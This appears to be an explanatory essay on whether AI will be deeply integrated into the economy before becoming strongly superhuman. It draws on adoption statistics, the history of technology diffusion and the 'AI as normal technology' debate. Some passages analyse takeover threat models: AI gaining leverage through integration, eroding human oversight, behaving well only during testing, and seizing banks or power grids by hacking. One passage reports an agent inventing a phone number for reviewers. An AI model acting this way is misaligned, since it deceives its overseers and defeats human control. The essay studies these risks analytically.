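# Whether AI will be deeply integrated into the economy before it becomes strongly superhuman

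## The two possible orders of events and why the order matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could take over most of the work people now do in offices, warehouses and call centres. They could also become far more intelligent than any person. If both happen, the order matters because it affects how AI systems might come to hold power over people and what people can usefully do beforehand.

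If integration comes first, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) run payroll, book freight and answer customers in nearly every company, though they are only about as good as a decent employee. Nobody has built anything much smarter, but a week without the agents would leave wages unpaid and shelves empty. If strongly superhuman AI comes first, a laboratory has a system that outthinks every human expert on almost every subject, while most offices look as they do now, with people at desks and a chatbot open in a browser tab.

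*Roughly human-level AI* can do most cognitive jobs about as well as a competent professional, but not far better. *Strongly superhuman capability* is ability far above that of the best human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks, so a program that beats every mathematician but cannot run a client's project for a month is not strongly superhuman. *Deep integration* means that AI performs most of the economy's cognitive and operational work, and the economy could not quickly adapt to running without it.

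*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI with broad human-level ability. It also separates three stages that forecasters often confuse: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; firms then build it into products and workflows; and only after that does it measurably affect productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The order of events then depends on whether strongly superhuman AI is developed during those fifteen years.

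Deep integration and strongly superhuman AI may each never happen, but if both do, their order depends on two lengths of time, both counted from the day that roughly human-level AI exists. The first is the time adoption still needs to reach deep integration, and the second is the *takeoff period*, the time AI needs to get from roughly human-level to strongly superhuman. If adoption needs ten more years, strongly superhuman AI comes first with a takeoff period of two years, and deep integration comes first with a takeoff period of fifteen.

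### Four things that "integration" can mean

People call firms AI adopters based on very different facts. *Breadth* is the share of firms or people that use AI at all. *Intensity* is the share of working time or tasks that AI handles. *Autonomy* is the share of AI's work that takes effect without human review, and *dependence* is how much would be lost by switching the systems off.

At a hypothetical plumbing-parts wholesaler with 400 employees, 380 open a chatbot at least once a week, so breadth is 95%. They use it for about twenty minutes of an eight-hour day, mostly to tidy up emails, so intensity is near 4%. They read everything before they send it. If the chatbot became unavailable, they would be annoyed but would write their own emails. The firm is a heavy adopter by number of users, but hardly any of its office work depends on AI.

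In the firm's warehouse, by contrast, a planning system decides each night which parts to reorder and which lorry will carry them. Only three people ever open it, and it accounts for perhaps 2% of the firm's tasks. Nobody checks its orders. The two planners who used to do this by hand have retired, and their spreadsheets are four years out of date, so without the system the firm would stop shipping within days. Breadth and intensity are therefore tiny in the warehouse, while autonomy and dependence are close to total. At the complaints desk, AI drafts nine out of ten letters and a clerk signs each one, so intensity is high but the AI formally has no autonomy.

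A human signature on an AI's work may not be much of a check. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it. A clerk who has signed four thousand good letters from an AI is in a similar position. Intensity of use is also easy to mismeasure. A researcher who measures how long employees spend with AI will miss the planning it does overnight, which takes no human time, and will miss more as autonomy rises.

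Real figures also depend heavily on which aspect of integration they measure. The US Census Bureau reported in late April 2026 that 19.8% of American businesses had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks. Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods and services, and the last figure was 10%. Some of the difference will be real growth over the six months between, but much of it probably comes from the change in wording.

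Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tried to measure depth instead in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. They had a language model grade large listed American companies from 1 to 5, based on the passages about AI in their annual reports. A 5 means AI is central to the company's strategy and financial performance and is embedded across its functions. In 2025, 11% of companies earned a 5, another 10% were using AI in production, and 18% gave no sign of using it. Yu and colleagues call the top grade deep integration, but it is a much weaker condition than the one defined above. Meta earns a 5 largely for what it tells investors about AI in its products and its efficiency. The scale does not measure whether Meta could carry on without AI, or how much of its work people still do.

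*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's internal data on its workplace version of ChatGPT, finds that many kinds of workers use it for many kinds of tasks, some much more heavily than others. Anthropic's Economic Index report (2025) describes early adoption as concentrated in a few regions and, within firms, in a few tasks. The two companies have different customers and their studies are most of a year apart, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

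Dependence is the hardest of the four to observe, because a firm may not discover how dependent it is until something breaks. But there are reasons to expect it to grow. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, a survey of the economics of adoption, points out that a firm pays most of the cost of a new technology at the start, much of it in learning, and cannot recover it. After that, even a disappointing technology is usually worth keeping, and firms rarely return to the old one, which is a mild kind of dependence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts a stronger kind, in which AI-managed operations move so fast that competitors need still more AI to keep up. In this prediction, the systems begin with emails and end up managing supply chains too complex for any person. The wholesaler's retired planners show how a firm could reach part of this dependence without competitive pressure.

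### How adoption spreads

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from invention into products, habits and organisations. The share of adopters often follows an S-shaped curve over time, staying low at first, then climbing steeply, then levelling off.

The shape of the adoption curve has more than one explanation. Dearing, in *Diffusion of innovations*, attributes the steep part to informal opinion leaders, whom other people watch and copy; adoption later slows because fewer non-adopters remain. According to Hall, economists tend to start from how each adopter weighs costs and benefits. If most firms have broadly similar needs, a modest fall in price or gain in reliability can lead many of them to adopt within a short time.

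The order is hard to predict because the early part of an S-curve reveals little about the rest. A figure of 19.8% could come just before a steep rise or partway through a long, gradual one. Each dimension also has its own curve. Breadth can reach its maximum, with everyone using AI for something, while dependence has barely begun to rise.

The speed of AI progress also affects the speed of adoption, but the direction is unclear. Hall stresses that firms choose between adopting now and later, and that waiting has value while the benefits are uncertain. A firm that expects a much better model next spring has a reason to put off rebuilding its accounts department around the current one. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Acemoglu and Lensman, which similarly finds that adoption should be slower when a technology is improving fast and its failures could do great damage. Sarma and colleagues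 note, however, that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment by working out how to fit into each organisation. The reasons to wait fit the thesis that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects arrive at the pace of adoption. AI's help with deployment matters most once AI is very capable, and by then it may be too late for deep integration to come first.

The order may also differ from one sector to another. Technology firms make up two-thirds of the companies that Yu and colleagues grade as deeply integrated. Software companies might hand over most of their work to AI while it is still roughly human-level, and hospitals might do so only after far more capable systems exist. Integration would then come first in software but not in medicine, and the answer for the whole economy would depend on how much of it resembles each sector.

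Neither event is likely to happen on a single day. Sarma and colleagues describe two ways capability and adoption could advance at different rates. Rapid gains could stay inside laboratories, where outsiders would see little of them, or firms could adopt modest improvements so quickly that the economy changes without a dramatic jump in ability. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think capability and adoption will increase together. On that view, the two events would overlap, with AI becoming more superhuman each year as it spreads through the economy.

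### Forethought's case for studying the sequence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut argue that the order of events deserves study in its own right in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. They sketch three trajectories. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and the world suddenly faces superintelligence with its institutions much as they are today. In a "turbocharged economy", AI systems take on increasingly large tasks and drive growth in many sectors. Many people lose their jobs, society learns by trial and error to handle AI agents of roughly human ability, and the intelligence explosion begins in earnest only later. In the third trajectory, "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people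 find information, make decisions and coordinate.

In the silent explosion, superhuman capability clearly comes first. The turbocharged economy matches deep integration less closely, because an economy can boom while people still do most of the work. "Epistemics first" shows how AI can have wide influence without being widely used. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, gives the example of automated forecasts that only journalists consult, and that reach everyone else through the news.

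Different trajectories call for different preparations. According to Forethought, someone who expects the silent explosion should get ready to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown, and can leave most other problems for later. Someone who expects the turbocharged economy should work on legal and technical rules for human-level agents, and plan for governments that cannot keep up with private companies. That path could make society richer and more practised at handling AI by the time superintelligence arrives, but it could also create a growing unemployed class and leave small groups making the key decisions out of public view.

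An obvious objection is that superintelligence matters most whenever it comes, so people should prepare for that and ignore everything else. The authors reply that this amounts to betting on something close to the silent explosion. The bet makes sense if progress will be too fast for earlier systems to change much, or if people working today have unusual influence in that scenario. The authors doubt both, because technologies rarely advance in large jumps, today's systems already seem close to being capable enough to cause important changes, and adoption can be sudden once a product is reliable enough, as it was with smartphones and navigation apps. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the history of gradual progress comes from technologies that did not do their own research, as AI would in the silent explosion. The authors respond in a footnote that self-improvement seems more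 continuous than some stories imply, but they leave the argument for later articles.

The essay's boldest suggestion is that the order might be "pretty malleable". It considers the silent explosion unusually dangerous, and proposes that funders and developers try to avoid it by speeding up other uses of AI, especially those that contribute little to superintelligence. It lists investment, faster adoption of some technologies and slower adoption of others as ways to change the order, but gives no example of anyone having changed such an order before. Pushing adoption may also speed up superhuman capability, because ordinary businesses and AI laboratories use the same general-purpose models, and revenue from those businesses pays for the laboratories' research. Tools for forecasting or negotiation might avoid this problem better than general agents would. The essay expresses more confidence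 that the order matters than in its tentative answers about the order.

### Why the order bears on dominance

To prevail over people, an AI system would need access to important systems as well as intelligence. Sotala observes that someone with merely human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. If people still ran most institutions, a superhuman AI would start with little such access and would need a very large advantage in ability to gain it through persuasion, hacking or invention. AI systems that already ran payments, freight and parts of the armed forces would have that access from the start. This is *integration leverage*, the power AI systems hold because essential work already runs through them. The more of that work runs through AI, the smaller the advantage in intelligence it needs to prevail. How small is unknown, and the *International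 AI Safety Report 2026* records that experts disagree about the capabilities a loss of control would require. It also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control erodes without any attack. Integration leverage is limited because it is spread across many separate systems. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects more and more power to run "via" superintelligent agents as they enter crucial economic and military functions. But if no single agent could take over alone, the danger he describes requires many agents to coordinate, or to seek power separately and faster than people can notice and correct it.

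## Evidence from history: how long earlier technologies took to spread

Whether AI is deeply integrated into the economy before it becomes strongly superhuman depends on how long adoption takes and how long the takeoff period lasts. Of the two, only adoption has a long historical record. Economic historians have dated the spread of dozens of technologies. The best-known case is the electric motor. Manufacturers could buy one in the 1880s, but American manufacturing as a whole gained little from it until the 1920s.

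### Why factories took forty years to gain from electricity

In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economist Paul David drew attention to the delay between the arrival of electric power and its economic effects. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Devine's "From Shafts to Wires" (1983) reports that electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and about 78% in 1929.

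A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and an engine breakdown could stop the whole plant. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

Manufacturers at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some firms adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. These firms could switch off idle departments, and they typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. The savings mattered little because fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product.

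The large gain came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. With no shafts overhead, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order the work was done, run cranes anywhere in the building and alter one department without stopping the others. Buildings could be lighter and have only one storey. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers.

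So some firms knew of the benefit almost two decades before the surge in manufacturing as a whole. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow pace largely to old factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Owners added motors to buildings designed for steam and got only part of the benefit. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and cheap power from large utilities became widespread only after about 1914. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that kept its overhead shafts until 1962.

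Manufacturing output relative to inputs of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. David and Wright attribute this surge only partly to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so firms had a strong reason to reorganise work just as many of them were building new plants. With different immigration laws, electric motors might have raised productivity later or by less.

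Another reason for the long delay was that American firms went first. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as America's. British firms could copy a design that American firms had spent decades working out. If the slow part of adopting AI is discovering how to organise a company around it, the first few companies may take years and the rest may follow much faster.

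### Tractors and the years of keeping horses

Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* traces the spread of the tractor across American farms from 1910 to 1960. Many farmers used tractors and horses side by side for a long time, largely because early tractors could not do every job. Larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors, and adopting one encouraged a farmer to work more land. In the working-paper version, Olmstead and Rhode also treat the change as a decision about replacing capital, and conclude that the shift came far sooner than historians had generally thought. Presumably farmers stopped investing in horses well before they stopped using them.

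American farms eventually became almost completely dependent on tractors. Steckel and White report that the number of people working on farms fell from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, while the population more than tripled, and that horses and mules almost disappeared. A farmer who still has horses can get through a season with a broken tractor, but the same breakdown is an emergency once the horses, the harness and the people who knew how to use them are gone. A count of tractor owners would not show this change. Offices may go through a similar stage, in which AI does much of the work but enough people remain who could take it back.

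### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, productivity growth in the 1980s was the slowest for decades, slower even than in the Great Depression. David argued that it was too early to be disappointed. Computers accounted for under 2% of the services American firms obtained from durable equipment in 1979, and 18.4% by 1992. David and Wright compare the computerisation of the late 1980s to the electrification of factories at the start of the twentieth century. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, but the boom faded within about a decade.

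Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave a general explanation of such delays, which they called the productivity J-curve. Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who settle 100,000 claims a year, and ten of them spend a year rebuilding the claims process around a new technology. The firm settles 90,000 claims on the same payroll, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. It has also produced a better process, but the statistics mostly do not count that as output. The next year all 100 employees return to claims and settle 130,000. The jump in measured productivity overstates the gain, because the statistics do not count the new process as capital that the firm had to pay for. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

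The J-curve explains how a technology can be important while productivity statistics show no gain. It does not help much in telling an important technology from a useless one, because economists would also expect flat productivity if firms were wasting their money. It also can't be used to work out when firms became dependent on a technology. Once the insurer had dismantled its old process, it could not easily go back, even in its worst year.

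### Have adoption lags become shorter?

Single cases may be unrepresentative, so Diego Comin and several co-authors estimated adoption lags for many technologies at once. An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. In simplified form, their model of the diffusion curve is

y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of the technology's output or use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the lag. Use grows very fast just after arrival and then more slowly, so the bend in a country's curve indicates how long ago the technology arrived. The height of the curve, a, partly reflects how intensively the country uses it.

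Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention. Comin and Mestieri (*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, 2017) found an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, with very large differences between technologies.

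| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

*Estimates from Fink and colleagues, averaged across countries.*

The lags have clearly become shorter. Fink and colleagues estimate that a technology invented a century after another arrives in about a third of the time. Some of this decline comes from poor countries catching up, and in advanced economies alone the lag falls by about half per century. The evidence for an acceleration since 1990 is weaker, because it rests on three generations of mobile network and the data include everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Recent technologies can also be slow to arrive. Electric cars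 took more than twice as long as personal computers and mobile phones, which have the same assigned year of invention.

A forty-year average is a poor forecast for AI. It includes many countries that adopted technologies late, and it measures only the time until a technology arrives. AI has already arrived in most of the world. Deep integration requires intensive use, which early arrival has not ensured. Comin and Mestieri found that, over time, new technologies began reaching poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how much the two groups used them widened.

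### Generative AI compared with computers and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They modelled their questions on a government survey that began asking about computers in 1984, and timed each technology from its first mass-market product. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT, 27% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, according to the paper's published version. Counting use at home as well, the figure was 45% of adults under 65. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports 20% adoption for the internet after two years and for the personal computer after three.

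Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares the spread of ChatGPT with that of household goods. The time successful products took to reach 70% of American households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. If that trend had continued, ChatGPT would have taken about eight years to reach 10% of the population. It took just under two, counting weekly users.

These comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Fink and colleagues date the personal computer from 1973, eight years before the IBM PC, and language models are older than ChatGPT. But Epoch AI notes that starting from GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, adds only two years, so AI is still ahead of the trend.

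A more serious objection is that using a chatbot takes much less commitment than using a computer did. An office that bought a computer in 1984 paid a lot for it and probably expected someone to use it for much of the day. Anyone can use a chatbot for free to shorten a single email. Bick and colleagues suggest that low cost and ease of use may explain the faster uptake. Among people who used generative AI at work, only about a third used it for an hour or more on the days they used it, and the published version estimates that it was used for between 1 and 7% of all working hours in late 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, reports that nearly 90% of users use generative AI every week but only a quarter use it every day.

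The objection is probably right about intensity, though nobody can check it properly because the 1984 survey only asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. Some who said yes may have used one just twice a week. But low cost also makes it easier for firms to deepen their use of AI. A factory owner had to scrap a working plant to get the full benefit of motors, whereas a firm that wants more from AI already has the computers and the network. It still has to reorganise its work, which accounted for most of the gain from electrification and much of the delay.

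### What the cases cannot settle

David and Wright warned in 1999 against predicting the future of computers from the history of electricity. A similar pace in two periods may be a coincidence, and the path of a technology depends on business decisions and policies that nobody has made yet. David later defended the comparison against sceptics who thought electrification and computerisation had little in common, but his defence does not automatically extend to AI.

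The most important difference is that no earlier technology could help to install itself. Factories needed engineers to work out where electric motors should go, and there were too few engineers. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and supply the engineering free, because the gains from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, did not come automatically. Sarma and colleagues noted that sufficiently capable AI might help with the equivalent work in an office. This would shorten delays caused by scarce expertise. It would do less about delays caused by owners who refuse to write off old equipment, by slow construction or by regulators.

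AI is also improving unusually fast while firms adopt it. Electricity and computers became much cheaper as they spread, but a factory that installed motors in 1905 kept them for years. Epoch AI found that developers who pay for Anthropic's models through an API move almost all their use to the newest model within two months. So once a firm has connected AI to its systems, a more capable model can take over more of the work without a second installation. Historical adoption times include the replacement of old equipment at every stage, so they may overstate how long the later stages of AI adoption will take.

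The history of earlier technologies shows how fast AI adoption would have to be, though it can't be used to estimate the length of the takeoff period. Electric motors took about 45 years to go from their first use in a factory to 78% of capacity, rising from 53% to 78% in the last ten. If AI adoption were about halfway along when roughly human-level AI arrived, and continued at the pace of that last decade, a takeoff period of two or three years would still bring strongly superhuman AI before deep integration. For deep integration to come first with so short a takeoff, AI would have to spread several times faster than motors did in the 1920s, or most of the adoption would have to happen before AI reached human level.

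## The argument that adoption, not capability, sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades, even if the technology improves very quickly. They expect AI to spread at a pace similar to that of electric motors. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of those motors, largely because they had to rebuild their factories first. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, but they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

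Slow adoption alone would make deep integration less likely to come first, because AI would have more time to become strongly superhuman. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI cannot become very powerful until people deploy it. This second claim matters more for the order of events, and there is less evidence for it.

### Four stages and what slows each of them

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its effects on society into four stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank.

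| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers make AI more capable | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some knowledge requires experiments on people |
| Products | Developers turn a capability into something useful | An AI code editor | Reliability, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | People and firms start using the product | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Learning the product and changing habits |
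| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change | Extreme personalisation | Many people have to act together |

In law, the stages are far apart. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The exam mostly rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well. Preparing a court filing takes judgement about strategy, and reasonable lawyers disagree about the right answer. To automate that work, a developer has to build a product and test it with lawyers. The lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and a firm that bills by the hour may have to change how it charges.

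Adoption is slowest where mistakes hurt people. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in effect it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

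In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways in which institutions use machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these tools use statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, because testers struggle to predict how a complicated model will behave in conditions they have not tried. Another possible reason is that complicated models add little accuracy when predicting from only a few facts about each person. In that case, the delay would be weaker evidence of how institutions will treat a technology that is clearly better.

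### Why progress may itself depend on use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers cannot perfect AI in a laboratory for many important tasks, so slow adoption holds back its capabilities. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, and it could lose any number of games without harming anyone. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which a better car can drive in more places and collect more data, which engineers use to improve it further. But this took more than two decades, because putting ten thousand unready cars on the road at once would kill people, so each round of deployment could be only somewhat larger than the one before.

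Developers may have to repeat this process in every industry, and sometimes in every organisation. Much of the knowledge in a firm is only in its employees' heads, such as which customer pays late but reliably. Firms may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies, and in areas such as healthcare the law may forbid it. Learning more about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will let anyone scale those up quickly.

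For similar reasons, they do not expect AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself. An AI that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) also argues that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

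The argument from feedback is much stronger for some tasks than for others. A computer can quickly check whether a program passes its tests or a formal proof is valid, so AI can practise programming and mathematics much as AlphaZero practised chess, but nobody can check a hospital merger that way. A laboratory could therefore build AI that is far ahead of people in easily checked subjects with little help from the rest of the economy. To be strongly superhuman, however, AI must also be very good at nearly everything else, including work where feedback takes months. The need for deployment could hold AI back in that work, unless it learns to manage with far less feedback.

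### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They consider it poorly defined and doubt that it fits on a single scale. They argue that AI's impact depends on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. People today can do far more than their Stone Age ancestors, mainly because they have better tools and institutions rather than better brains. On this view, AI is another tool that adds to what people can do.

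*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, answers that a vague concept can still be useful. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both. This seems right, but it doesn't answer most of the point about power, because a brilliant system that controls nothing has to get control of something before it can do much.

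Methods could therefore improve faster than people adopt them, but even a very capable system would have little power until people deployed it, which would take a long time. It would also have to work well in minor jobs first. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its developers will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with important decisions.

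But AI would also gain integration leverage this way, because people would give more responsibility to systems that behaved well. If some systems behaved well only during testing, they would get that responsibility too. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on, including by examining the insides of their models and using AI to detect it. They also expect people to stay in control and spend more of their working time supervising AI.

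### The reply that the boldest adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it argues that they looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can now open a chatbot without asking anyone. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

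Companies can be reckless too. In 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then began calling itself "MechaHitler". X took Grok down briefly, then restored it, and according to the AI Futures Project, millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

The figure for doctors is hard to reconcile with one in the guide. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for routine jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably asked different questions, and neither figure measures how often a doctor changed a treatment because of AI. People clearly do adopt chatbots without waiting for their institutions, but the surveys don't show that they hand over important decisions.

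More important for the order of events, the AI Futures Project argues that most of the economy can adopt AI slowly without affecting its scenario. Only AI laboratories, governments and armed forces need to adopt it early. Laboratories face little regulation and are very good at using their own models, so little stops them from using AI to speed up AI research. Once a laboratory has superintelligence, it could use it to get past obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Strongly superhuman AI would then come first, and deep integration would follow with its help.

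Another part of the reply is that learning need not be slow. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so self-driving cars presumably took decades because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and that could change. The comparison is a little uneven, because teenagers start with sixteen years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. But if AI also started with broad experience of the world, it might need far less practice on each new job.

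### The rejoinder, and why attackers are an exception

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor respond that making a capability available to hundreds of millions of people does not mean that they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI first put "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before answering, into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. This example supports both sides, because hardly anyone had picked a better model from a menu, but OpenAI could remove that obstacle by changing its product. Other obstacles will be harder to remove. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it.

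*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) accepts that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change. The paper presents this as a clarification. The prediction about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while the views on misuse depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

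They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same exception would apply to an AI system acting on its own. A system that could break into computer networks might get control of banks or power stations without anyone granting it. It would then have power without deployment, which their account seems to rule out by putting deployment first.

They answer that defenders can use the same capabilities. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find its flaws, have been far better at this than unaided people for years. Attackers could freely use them too, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing and made software safer. The authors admit that the early internet completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences today. Slow adoption could make this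 worse. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI for its paperwork may also take years to adopt it for security, and attackers will start using AI before then.

The original essay leaves out military AI, which its authors thought needed separate analysis. The AI Futures Project expects armed forces to be one of the three groups that matter most, so the essay does not answer that part of the project's reply.

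### What would count against the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor insist that a technical breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects even when capabilities advance quickly. They acknowledge that many readers find the core of the thesis almost tautological. This makes the thesis harder to test, but they have agreed on at least one outcome that would prove them wrong.

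In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two teams. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. This goes well beyond roughly human-level AI. Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries gradually handing over tasks as they become convinced that AI is reliable, although the *AI 2027* team thinks this could change somewhat before then. Both teams also agree that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

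*AI 2027* judged this more likely than not. Three of its authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Since both teams expect gradual adoption before strong AGI, slow adoption today is poor evidence for either of them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critical essay, also grants that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Gradual adoption is a problem for anyone who expects integration to come first, because if AI spreads gradually until about 2033 and strong AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, most of the economy will probably not be deeply integrated by then. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this conclusion because they do not think strong AGI can be built in a laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs.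 Life* draws the same distinction between superintelligence developed in relative isolation and progress that depends on feedback from real use.

The dispute could become an argument about definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. Suppose a laboratory's model did everything well in realistic trials, but few firms had yet found a way to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the model was not yet strong AGI, while their critics could say that it was, but people were not using it. To avoid this, the two sides would need to agree beforehand on what a laboratory has to demonstrate.

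According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In spring 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. A year later, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026), they and their colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review process, which involved signing the app, publishing a privacy policy and filling in forms. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where its login details were and invented a phone number for the reviewers, and a person had to deal with one of these mistakes.

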